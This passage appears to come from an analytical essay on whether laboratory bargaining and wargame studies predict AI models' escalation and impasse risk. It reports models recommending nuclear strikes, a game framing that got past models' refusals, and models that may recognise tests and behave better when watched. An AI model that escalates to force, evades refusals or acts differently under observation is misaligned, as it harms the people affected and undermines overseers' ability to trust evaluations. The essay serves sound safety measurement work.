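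The rules of the game probably explain part of this. If one side conceded while the other pressed on, the conceding side lost territory and got nothing in return. One of the eight concessions was to propose a ceasefire, but the other side had no way to accept it, and no agreement short of surrender could end the crisis. In several scenarios, the models were also warned that a leader who backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges. But the models were willing to return to the start line, which carried almost the same penalty as a symbolic concession, so they do seem to have avoided options that read as giving way.

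GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when its games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games. With one, it won six games out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Similarly, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* found that models went to war more often when the game had a finite number of periods. However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios. In one, defeat would mean imprisonment or execution for the leader. In another, whoever held more territory at the deadline would take everything, which made the prize indivisible. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

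Payne also concludes that threats rarely worked. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. To judge whether the threats had any effect, one would need to compare this figure with how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

### What counts as an impasse in a crisis

Payne reports wins and losses, which are difficult to convert into an impasse rate. Under the rules, one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, and every game had a winner. No agreement could have improved both scores, so the impasse rate was zero.

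The story, however, implies that two leaders who cared about their countries would both prefer a given division of territory without nuclear strikes to the same division with them. By that standard, the 20 games with nuclear use were all impasses. The exception, a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, ran for all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, but it also ended without an agreement.

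The impasse rate is therefore 0 or 95 per cent, depending on whether the models were playing for the score or for the countries in the story. A simulation could avoid this ambiguity by letting the two sides sign a settlement and subtracting the damage of war from both scores. The experimenter could then calculate a settlement range and count the games in which the sides failed to reach an agreement within it.

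### The same games with and without a story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much shorter crises, in which failure is easier to define. It contains 1,535 scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a public catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is structured as one of six two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The study tested fifteen models, and in the main results each model advised both sides separately.

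The two sides reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of scenarios. The other 39 per cent combines results from six games and includes answers the software could not read and some outcomes in which one side gave way, so it is not an impasse rate. In the Chicken scenarios, where an impasse is a crash, a group of six models crashed only 6 per cent of the time.

Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories and gave models only the payoffs, with the choices labelled "Action A" and "Action B". This is the closest thing here to a direct comparison between a laboratory game and a crisis. The next table shows how often four of the models reached the best joint outcome in three of the games. The bare-payoff rates are the original rates plus the published changes, so rounding may make them slightly inaccurate.

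| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: story | Bare payoffs | Chicken: story | Bare payoffs | Battle of the sexes: story | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 92% | 94% | 68% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 91% | 94% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 91% | 93% | 57% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 54% | 92% | 50% | 14% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperated when the game was presented as a story, while two copies of Grok almost never did. Neither pair cooperated when it saw only the payoffs, so the difference between the models appeared only in the stories. In Chicken, most of the stronger models did about equally well with and without a story. Grok did worse with a story, so testing it on payoffs alone would have made it look as safe as the others.

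Of the three games, the battle of the sexes is the closest to a demand game. Both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one, as in the earlier scheduling example. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in about 32 per cent of the stories and 89 per cent of the games presented without a story, and most other models also did much worse without one. A laboratory rate would therefore have greatly overstated how often these models failed in the narrated crises.

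This seems to conflict with the earlier suspicion that symmetrical token games understate the risk of failure, but both could be true. The battle of the sexes has no even split, unlike a demand game, where 50–50 is an obvious compromise. When two copies of a model see only the payoffs, each is likely to insist on its own favourite, whereas a story can make one option seem more natural to both. Pairing different models in the stories raised the success rate by about 6 points, which Cobben and colleagues attribute to breaking this symmetry. A bare game may therefore understate the failure rate when the payoffs suggest an obvious compromise, and overstate it when only the circumstances would suggest one.

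Cobben and colleagues then added sentences to the scenarios to imitate messages, contracts, payments, penalties and mediation. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, the crash rate rose from 6 to 26 per cent with messages and to 38 per cent with contracts. When told that the other side would swerve, models often went straight. Alice faced the same problem earlier when she announced that she would settle for less.

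### Single decisions and whole crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), the latest of these studies, asked models for one decision at a time. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. It could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

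Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their responses to these scenarios. Most of those choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These figures are rates per decision, so they can't be compared directly with Payne's rates per crisis, which look far higher. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. A system that almost never makes a disastrous choice can still be dangerous if it makes many choices in each dispute.

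The scenarios of Jensen and colleagues have no opponent who responds, so they cannot produce an impasse. They do show how unstable a model's recommendation can be. The researchers ran each prompt five times with the options in a random order, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. If a model refuses to back down in one run and backs down in the next, a single run shows little about what it would do in a standoff.

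### How far wording moves the results

Models can also give very different answers to the same decision when only the language changes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a dispute over a resource. Only the advised country had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages and three situations.

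Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and never in Japanese when the country was already winning comfortably. When the two sides were level, the rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. The language made little difference when the country was about to lose, with rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no language effect and usually launched.

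Touchent then kept the prompt in English and varied the language in which the model had to reason. In the situation where Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction it had launched in 40 per cent, so telling it to write out its analysis in English apparently more than doubled the launch rate.

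Wording can also make models more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which the small model Mistral-7B played eight countries. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Asking the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Reducing the randomness of the model's output to almost nothing cut the average score by 48 per cent.

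Elbaum and Panter conclude that recent alarm about escalation by language models is premature, because users can reduce the escalation so easily. Their evidence comes from one small model and ten runs per condition, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Their conclusion also depends on a system's owner wanting restraint. An owner who wants a reputation for toughness could presumably add 50 words that encourage escalation.

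Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and a nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect what the models have learned about North Korea's likely behaviour, or a sensible judgement about a weak state's options, and the benchmark offers no way to determine which. Either way, a rate measured with invented countries may not apply to real ones, and a rate measured with unnamed companies may not apply to a dispute between two firms the model has read about.

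### Whether hard bargainers also escalate

A demand game would be an easy way to find dangerous models if the models that demand a lot in simple games were also the ones that escalated in crises. The best test would put the same models through both a demand game and a simulated crisis that the sides could settle. Neither Payne nor Cobben and colleagues included a demand game, so their evidence is indirect.

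Gemini 3 Flash played in both Affonso's games and Payne's crises. In Affonso's study it was the most cooperative of the 16 models that played one another, but in Payne's it was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war. Affonso also found that Anthropic's models claimed modest shares in the demand game. In Payne's study, however, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended crises against other models by escalating further than they would. These comparisons deserve little weight, because Gemini chose all-out war only once and the Anthropic comparison may involve different versions of Claude. But they don't suggest that modest demands or cooperative play in a simple game predict restraint in a crisis.

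A model's behaviour in one simulated crisis may not carry over to another. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's open-ended games that its opponents exploited it, but it launched in every one of Touchent's English runs, including when it was already winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use in 1.9 per cent of its escalation responses in Jensen and colleagues' study, but in 53 to 100 per cent of Touchent's English runs, depending on the situation.

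The set-up probably explains much of this. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, ruled out retaliation and didn't mention civilians. Most of the models may simply have followed the prompt. In Payne's crises, an opponent could strike back, and the game would usually go on. It would be hard to predict what GPT-5.2 would do in a third crisis without knowing which of these two set-ups the crisis resembled more.

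How much two models' advice differs also depends on the domain. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of models and found clear differences in 27 pairs on escalation, but in none on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons.

### Crises as tests and as fiction

A model may recognise a simulated crisis as a test and show more restraint than it otherwise would, which would make laboratory rates of conflict too low. Or it may treat the crisis as a story, in which a nuclear strike kills nobody and improves the plot, and this would make the rates too high.

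Cobben and colleagues used another language model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass it. They found such signs in 0.34 per cent of cases on average, and in no more than 2 per cent for any model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the search would also miss a model that assumed the crisis was fictional and played along.

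There is better evidence that models respond to the label "game". Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. With the game framing, all nine models answered, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 to 97 per cent of its English runs. The refusals don't show that the model would be peaceful in a real crisis, since refusing to give advice is not the same as advising restraint, but the launch rates come from a framing that got it to consider a question it would otherwise have refused.

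Payne's prompt also gave the models parts to play. It described one leader as cautious and image-conscious and the other as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. When Claude played the second leader, it wrote that its "unpredictable reputation" would keep the opponent guessing. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same descriptions and kept their habits when they changed sides. This is good evidence that the prompt did not determine their behaviour, but its rivalry and wounded pride may still have made all three more aggressive than a duller prompt would have.

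A more general reply is that a deployed system may also meet a crisis as text. A system that runs a data centre reads log files, messages from its owner and offers from a rival system, and it acts by writing commands. If a model treats a written crisis as fiction in the laboratory, it might make the same mistake about a real one, and its laboratory behaviour would then be a fair guide. A system that suspected that every emergency was a test could be especially dangerous, because it might wipe a rival's disks believing they were not real.

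This reply holds only to the extent that the two kinds of text look alike to the model. Real logs are long, dull and full of irrelevant detail, and they rarely tell the model that it is the president of a nuclear power. Real tools also return results that the model can check. If a model can tell the difference, it may be reckless in Payne's crises but careful in the data centre, or it may be reckless except when it suspects a test.

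An experimenter could test the fiction objection by presenting one dispute in three ways: as a game, as a written crisis with no mention of a game, and as a problem that comes up during ordinary work. In the last version, an agent running jobs in an isolated copy of a data centre would find that another agent was holding machines it needed, and that it could run a command to shut the other agent out. Afterwards, the experimenter could ask each model how likely it had thought real consequences were. If models used force equally often in all three versions, regardless of how real they said they had thought the consequences were, the objection would be much weaker. If they used it often in the game and hardly ever at work, rates from simulated crises would mainly measure how models play games.

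## Estimating the risk of a standoff from a laboratory rate

Even if a model behaved the same way in games, written crisis scenarios and ordinary work, its impasse rate would not show how often disputes will arise or what the model does when talks fail. The owner of a data centre would want to know both before letting the model run it.

### From a dispute to a fight

For two particular systems in a given month, the risk of a fight is the product of three chances:

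chance that a dispute arises × chance that it ends without agreement × chance that the failure leads to force

A laboratory impasse rate estimates only the second of the three chances, and only for disputes like those in the experiment. If the chances were 30, 10 and 20 per cent, multiplying them would give a 0.6 per cent risk of a fight each month, or about 7 per cent a year. Using the 10 per cent impasse rate as the monthly risk would overstate that risk by a factor of about 17, even if the rate had been measured perfectly.

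The middle chance also has to include warranted refusals and cases in which a system wipes its rival's disks without trying to negotiate, neither of which can happen in a demand game.

Negotiations can fail equally often in two settings and still carry very different risks of a fight. In the experiment by Miettinen and colleagues, talks failed about equally often in the base and low-chance conditions, but weaker players escalated much less in the low-chance condition. Roughly 46 per cent of negotiations would have ended in a fight in the base condition, compared with 27 per cent in the low-chance condition.

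A model with a higher impasse rate can even be less likely to end up in a fight. If model X fails to agree in 5 per cent of its disputes and uses force after half of those failures, 2.5 per cent of its disputes end in a fight. If model Y fails to agree in 20 per cent but uses force after only 2 per cent of those failures, 0.4 per cent of its disputes end in a fight. Y's risk is about a sixth of X's, although its laboratory impasse rate is four times as high. Y might bargain hard and try again the next day, while X settles almost everything but treats a failure as an emergency. Even if every failure without force led to another attempt at the same odds, the risks would rise only to about 2.6 per cent for X and 0.5 per cent for Y.

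An experimenter who measures both the chance that talks fail and the chance that a side would then fight can still get the wrong rate of fighting by multiplying the averages. Suppose half of all disputes involve an aggressive system, and that talks fail in 40 per cent of those disputes and a fight always follows. In the other half, talks never fail and neither side would use force anyway. The average failure rate is 20 per cent and the average willingness to fight is 50 per cent. Multiplying them gives fights in 10 per cent of disputes, but the true figure is 20 per cent, because all the failures involve the systems that are willing to fight. Failure and willingness to fight are also linked in Fearon's model with a hidden cost, where B refuses A's demand only when fighting would cost it little.

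The three chances also affect one another. A system with a reputation for using force may frighten others into agreeing, which lowers its impasse rate. A system that usually gives way may attract more challenges and so reach more impasses. If it fails to agree in 2 per cent of 500 disputes a year, it will have ten impasses, while a stubborn system that fails to agree in 10 per cent of 50 disputes will have five.

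### How many trials a low rate requires

Suppose two models bargain 60 times and always agree. If their true impasse rate were 5 per cent, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing every time (0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046). By the usual 95 per cent standard, the experiment therefore can't exclude a rate of nearly 5 per cent. In general, *n* trials without an impasse exclude only rates above about 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 trials to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 if one of them ends in impasse.

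The lowest rate in Zhou and colleagues' traffic study, one failure in 270 talks, is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per cent. Even a low rate could produce many failures, because AI systems could bargain far more often than people do. At 10,000 negotiations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean ten failures a day. If 2 per cent of those led to force, there would be a fight every five days on average.

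These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the disputes of interest. Running the same prompt 3,000 times shows only how a model responds to that prompt. Suppose one kind of dispute in 50 always makes a model fail. An experimenter who divides 3,000 trials equally among ten kinds picked at random has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. One who runs 3,000 randomly chosen disputes once each will almost certainly find it.

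The chance that a failure leads to force is harder to measure because only failed talks provide evidence about it. If talks fail 5 per cent of the time, an experimenter needs about 1,200 negotiations to see 60 failures. If none of the 60 leads to force, the chance of force after a failure could still be nearly 5 per cent. Starting each trial at the point where talks have failed would require fewer trials, but the staged failures might differ from those the models would produce themselves.

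### Levitt and List's doubts

More trials make an estimate more precise, but they don't make the laboratory more like the outside world. Economists have debated this problem for years with experiments on people. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that what people do in experiments depends not only on money but also on their sense of right and wrong, who is watching, the context, how they came to take part and the stakes.

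Experiments with sports card dealers illustrate the effect of being watched. When dealers sold real baseball cards in a laboratory, buyers who offered more money got better cards. At a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment, price and quality were hardly related unless a dealer's reputation was at risk. A language model that recognises a test may likewise make more modest demands than it would in real use, since developers train models partly on human approval.

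Selection could also make laboratory impasse rates too low. Levitt and List expect people with strong concern for others to stay out of financial markets and hire less scrupulous agents to trade for them. The owner of a data centre may likewise choose the toughest negotiator available, or tell an ordinary model to be tough. Instructions alone greatly changed the impasse rate in the traffic study, so the average over all available models may be a poor guide to the impasse rate of the models that owners would send into a dispute.

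Experimenters also limit what players can do. In the usual dictator game, people with $10 often give some of it to a stranger. Levitt and List report that they give little when the rules also allow them to take up to $10 from the stranger. In a demand game, a model can only name a number. If it also had a command that locked the other side out of the machines, it might demand more or skip bargaining altogether. But a real system could ask its owner for advice, which might prevent many impasses.

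Levitt and List think a laboratory number is better than none if a theory explains how the laboratory distorts it, because an experimenter who knows the direction and likely size of a distortion can allow for it. If test awareness were the only difference and always made models more accommodating, the laboratory impasse rate would be a minimum for the real one. But the higher stakes of a standoff could lower the real rate by making players who respond to incentives more careful. With distortions in both directions, and no good estimate of the size of either, the laboratory rate is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

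### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, one of the economists who ran the experiment on bargaining over a hidden sum, wrote a reply in the *Handbook of experimental economic methodology*. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarise his case in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. He argued that the differences between laboratory and field matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can remove most of them where necessary. He saw no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular outside setting fail to predict behaviour there. He also argued that many experiments aim to find general principles, so their results don't need to carry over to any particular setting.

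The last argument does not help anyone estimate the risk of a standoff. Camerer accepts that external validity is crucial when an experiment is meant to guide policy, and using one to decide whether a model is safe to put in charge of a data centre is such a case. A demand game can still be a good way to study how models form expectations about each other, even if its impasse rate predicts nothing outside the laboratory.

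Camerer's point about mirroring is stronger for AI systems than for people in one respect. An experimenter studying currency traders usually has to use students, or traders who know they are away from their desks. An experimenter studying a language model can run the same weights, instructions and tools that its owner will use. The consequences are much harder to reproduce, and so is an opponent whose owner has spent months looking for the model's weaknesses. A lack of evidence that mirrored experiments fail is also weaker than evidence that they succeed. Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions must wait for more field experiments connecting the laboratory to the settings of interest.

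Kessler and Vesterlund think both sides focused too much on the size of effects. Most experimenters, they say, care only about the direction, which carries over under weaker assumptions. A larger loss from failure, for example, will reduce impasses outside the laboratory as well as inside, provided it always moves the impasse rate in the same direction and no other difference between the settings reverses the effect. For the size of the effect to carry over, each increase in the loss would have to change the rate by the same amount, whatever the other conditions.

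They also describe two cases in which the direction reversed between the laboratory and the field. In laboratory experiments, sealed bids raised more money than Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone buys. A field study found the opposite. The price fell by about 1 or 2 per cent of its maximum every second in the laboratory, but by about 5 per cent a day in the field. A later laboratory experiment showed that the speed of the clock could account for the reversal. In the other case, charity auctions in which every bidder pays raised more than other methods in the laboratory but less in the field, where potential donors could stay away.

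Kessler and Vesterlund attribute these reversals to features of the situation that the experiments left out, not to faults in laboratory methods. That is a fair defence of laboratories, but a forecaster who relied on the experiments would still have been wrong. Both features could matter in a standoff. Two systems might exchange offers in milliseconds or over weeks, and an owner might refuse to let its system deal with a rival known for being stubborn.

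### Conditions for carrying a result to a new setting

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out to state formally what would have to be true for a laboratory result to carry over to other settings. They complain that researchers prefer the easy task of listing reasons why it might not, because whoever "cites 'threats' appears prudent, cautious and thoughtful".

In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the same treatment would work in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

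*P*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*<sub>lab</sub>(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*<sub>new</sub>(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, *z* is the age group, and do(*x*) means that the researchers set the treatment instead of letting people choose it.

Herbst and colleagues' Munich experiment shows how the formula would work for bargaining. When players made simultaneous demands, 26.9 per cent of nearly equal pairs and 53.2 per cent of unequal pairs fought. In a setting where 90 per cent of disputes are between unequal parties, the formula gives a fighting rate of 0.1 × 26.9 + 0.9 × 53.2, or about 51 per cent.

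Whether a change in procedure helps can depend on the mix of disputes. When the computer proposed a division instead, nearly equal pairs fought 33.6 per cent of the time and unequal pairs 35.9 per cent. Taken at face value, these rates mean that proposed divisions make fights more common if all disputes are between near-equals, but cut the fight rate from 51 to 36 per cent if 90 per cent of disputes are unequal. The two procedures produce the same fight rate when about 28 per cent of disputes are unequal. A laboratory can't show what share of real disputes are unequal, so someone would have to count them.

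The formula works only if each type of dispute ends in impasse equally often in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this condition can fail by replacing age with language skill. Skill has no effect on how well the treatment works, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, people with the same score will differ in age between the two cities and respond differently to the treatment. Weighting by skill could then give the wrong answer.

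The sum of money in a prompt may be a stand-in of the same kind, because it is probably correlated with real consequences only outside the laboratory. Even if an experimenter knew the impasse rate for every stated sum and the size of every real dispute, combining the two could give a badly misleading estimate of the risk of a standoff.

A third example, which may be more useful, is a treatment that works partly by changing something researchers can observe early, as when a drug prevents heart disease by lowering cholesterol. If only the drug's effect on cholesterol differs between two populations, researchers can measure cholesterol in people who take the drug in the new population and combine those measurements with the trial's results for each cholesterol level to estimate the risk of heart disease there. In bargaining, the treatment might be an instruction to be tough, and the early sign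 might be the opening demand.

Suppose that tough instructions produce a high opening demand in 80 per cent of laboratory talks, and that talks fail 40 per cent of the time after a high demand and 5 per cent after a moderate one. The laboratory failure rate is then 33 per cent. If deployed systems with the same instructions open high only 30 per cent of the time, the corrected rate is 15.5 per cent. Opening demands are visible in every negotiation, so analysts could make this correction without waiting for talks to fail. But it would be wrong if the owners who gave tough instructions were also the ones whose systems would have opened high anyway.

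Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a diagram of causes and effects, marking each part that might work differently in the new setting. Researchers assume that the unmarked parts stay the same. If every part is marked, the experiment contributes nothing. For a standoff, researchers would have to mark at least how the systems form expectations, how they respond to losses and when they use force. That would leave very little of the path from a prompt to a fight unmarked, so at present nobody can justify adjusting a laboratory rate to produce a forecast.

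### Testing predictions where they can be checked

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, faces the same difficulty in its plans to measure whether AI systems are prone to destructive conflict. In its *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor lists traits that could make conflict worse, including spite, vengefulness, risk-seeking and a tendency to escalate. Taylor wants measurements that predict how powerful systems would behave in a conflict, but concedes that researchers can't yet simulate such conflicts realistically enough to confirm the predictions, and may never be able to.

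Taylor instead proposes measurements that predict behaviour across the contexts researchers can check. Methods meant to measure the same trait should give similar results, and small changes in wording should not alter those results much. When two methods give different results, researchers should find out which better predicts what a model does in a new context. They should also look for cases where a measurement indicates a trait the model lacks or misses one it has.

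Impasse rates could go through a test of this kind. Twelve models might each bargain with a copy of themselves in five settings that become steadily less like a demand game:

1. a plain demand game over 100 tokens
2. the same game with unequal outside options
3. a game in which one side's cost of fighting is hidden
4. a long negotiation by message, with a cost for failure
5. ordinary work in an isolated copy of a data centre, where each agent needs machines that the other holds and can lock the other out

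The experimenters would use the first four settings to predict each model's impasse rate in the fifth, and publish the predictions before running the fifth. They would compare the errors in these predictions with the errors in a forecast that gives every model the same rate. If the predictions were no more accurate than that forecast, the measured rates would be of no use for choosing between models. The experimenters would also record how often each model locked the other out after talks failed, to see whether ranking the models by impasses gives the same order as ranking them by lockouts.

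An experiment needs about 430 trials per model in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 5 per cent impasse rate from a 10 per cent one. Testing twelve models in five settings would therefore take about 26,000 negotiations. Affonso ran more trials than that, but long negotiations cost more. With only twelve models, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings would have to be above about 0.59 to be distinguishable from chance. The experimenters should keep the details of the fifth setting private because, as Taylor warns, a measurement loses much of its value if developers use it in training.

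How quickly the predictions get worse would be informative. If the plain demand game predicted rankings well in the second setting, poorly in the fourth and not at all in the fifth, there would be little reason to believe it predicted anything about a standoff. Steady accuracy across all five would be encouraging, but nobody outside the experiment loses anything in these settings, unlike in a standoff. A model that behaves differently only when the damage is real would therefore pass every stage. Taylor also suggests that more advanced systems may deliberately behave well during tests.

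A sixth setting could use real but limited stakes. Two companies could let their agents bargain over spare computing time during normal operations, with a cap on each company's losses and staff able to step in. This would be close to the field experiments that Al-Ubaydli and List ask for.

Operators could also record each time systems with different owners claimed the same resource, whether the systems settled, and what each did if they didn't. Operators could then estimate directly how often disputes arise and how often failed talks lead to force. They might also learn from the systems' logs why talks failed, much as Quek used the minutes of Japanese meetings alongside an experiment.
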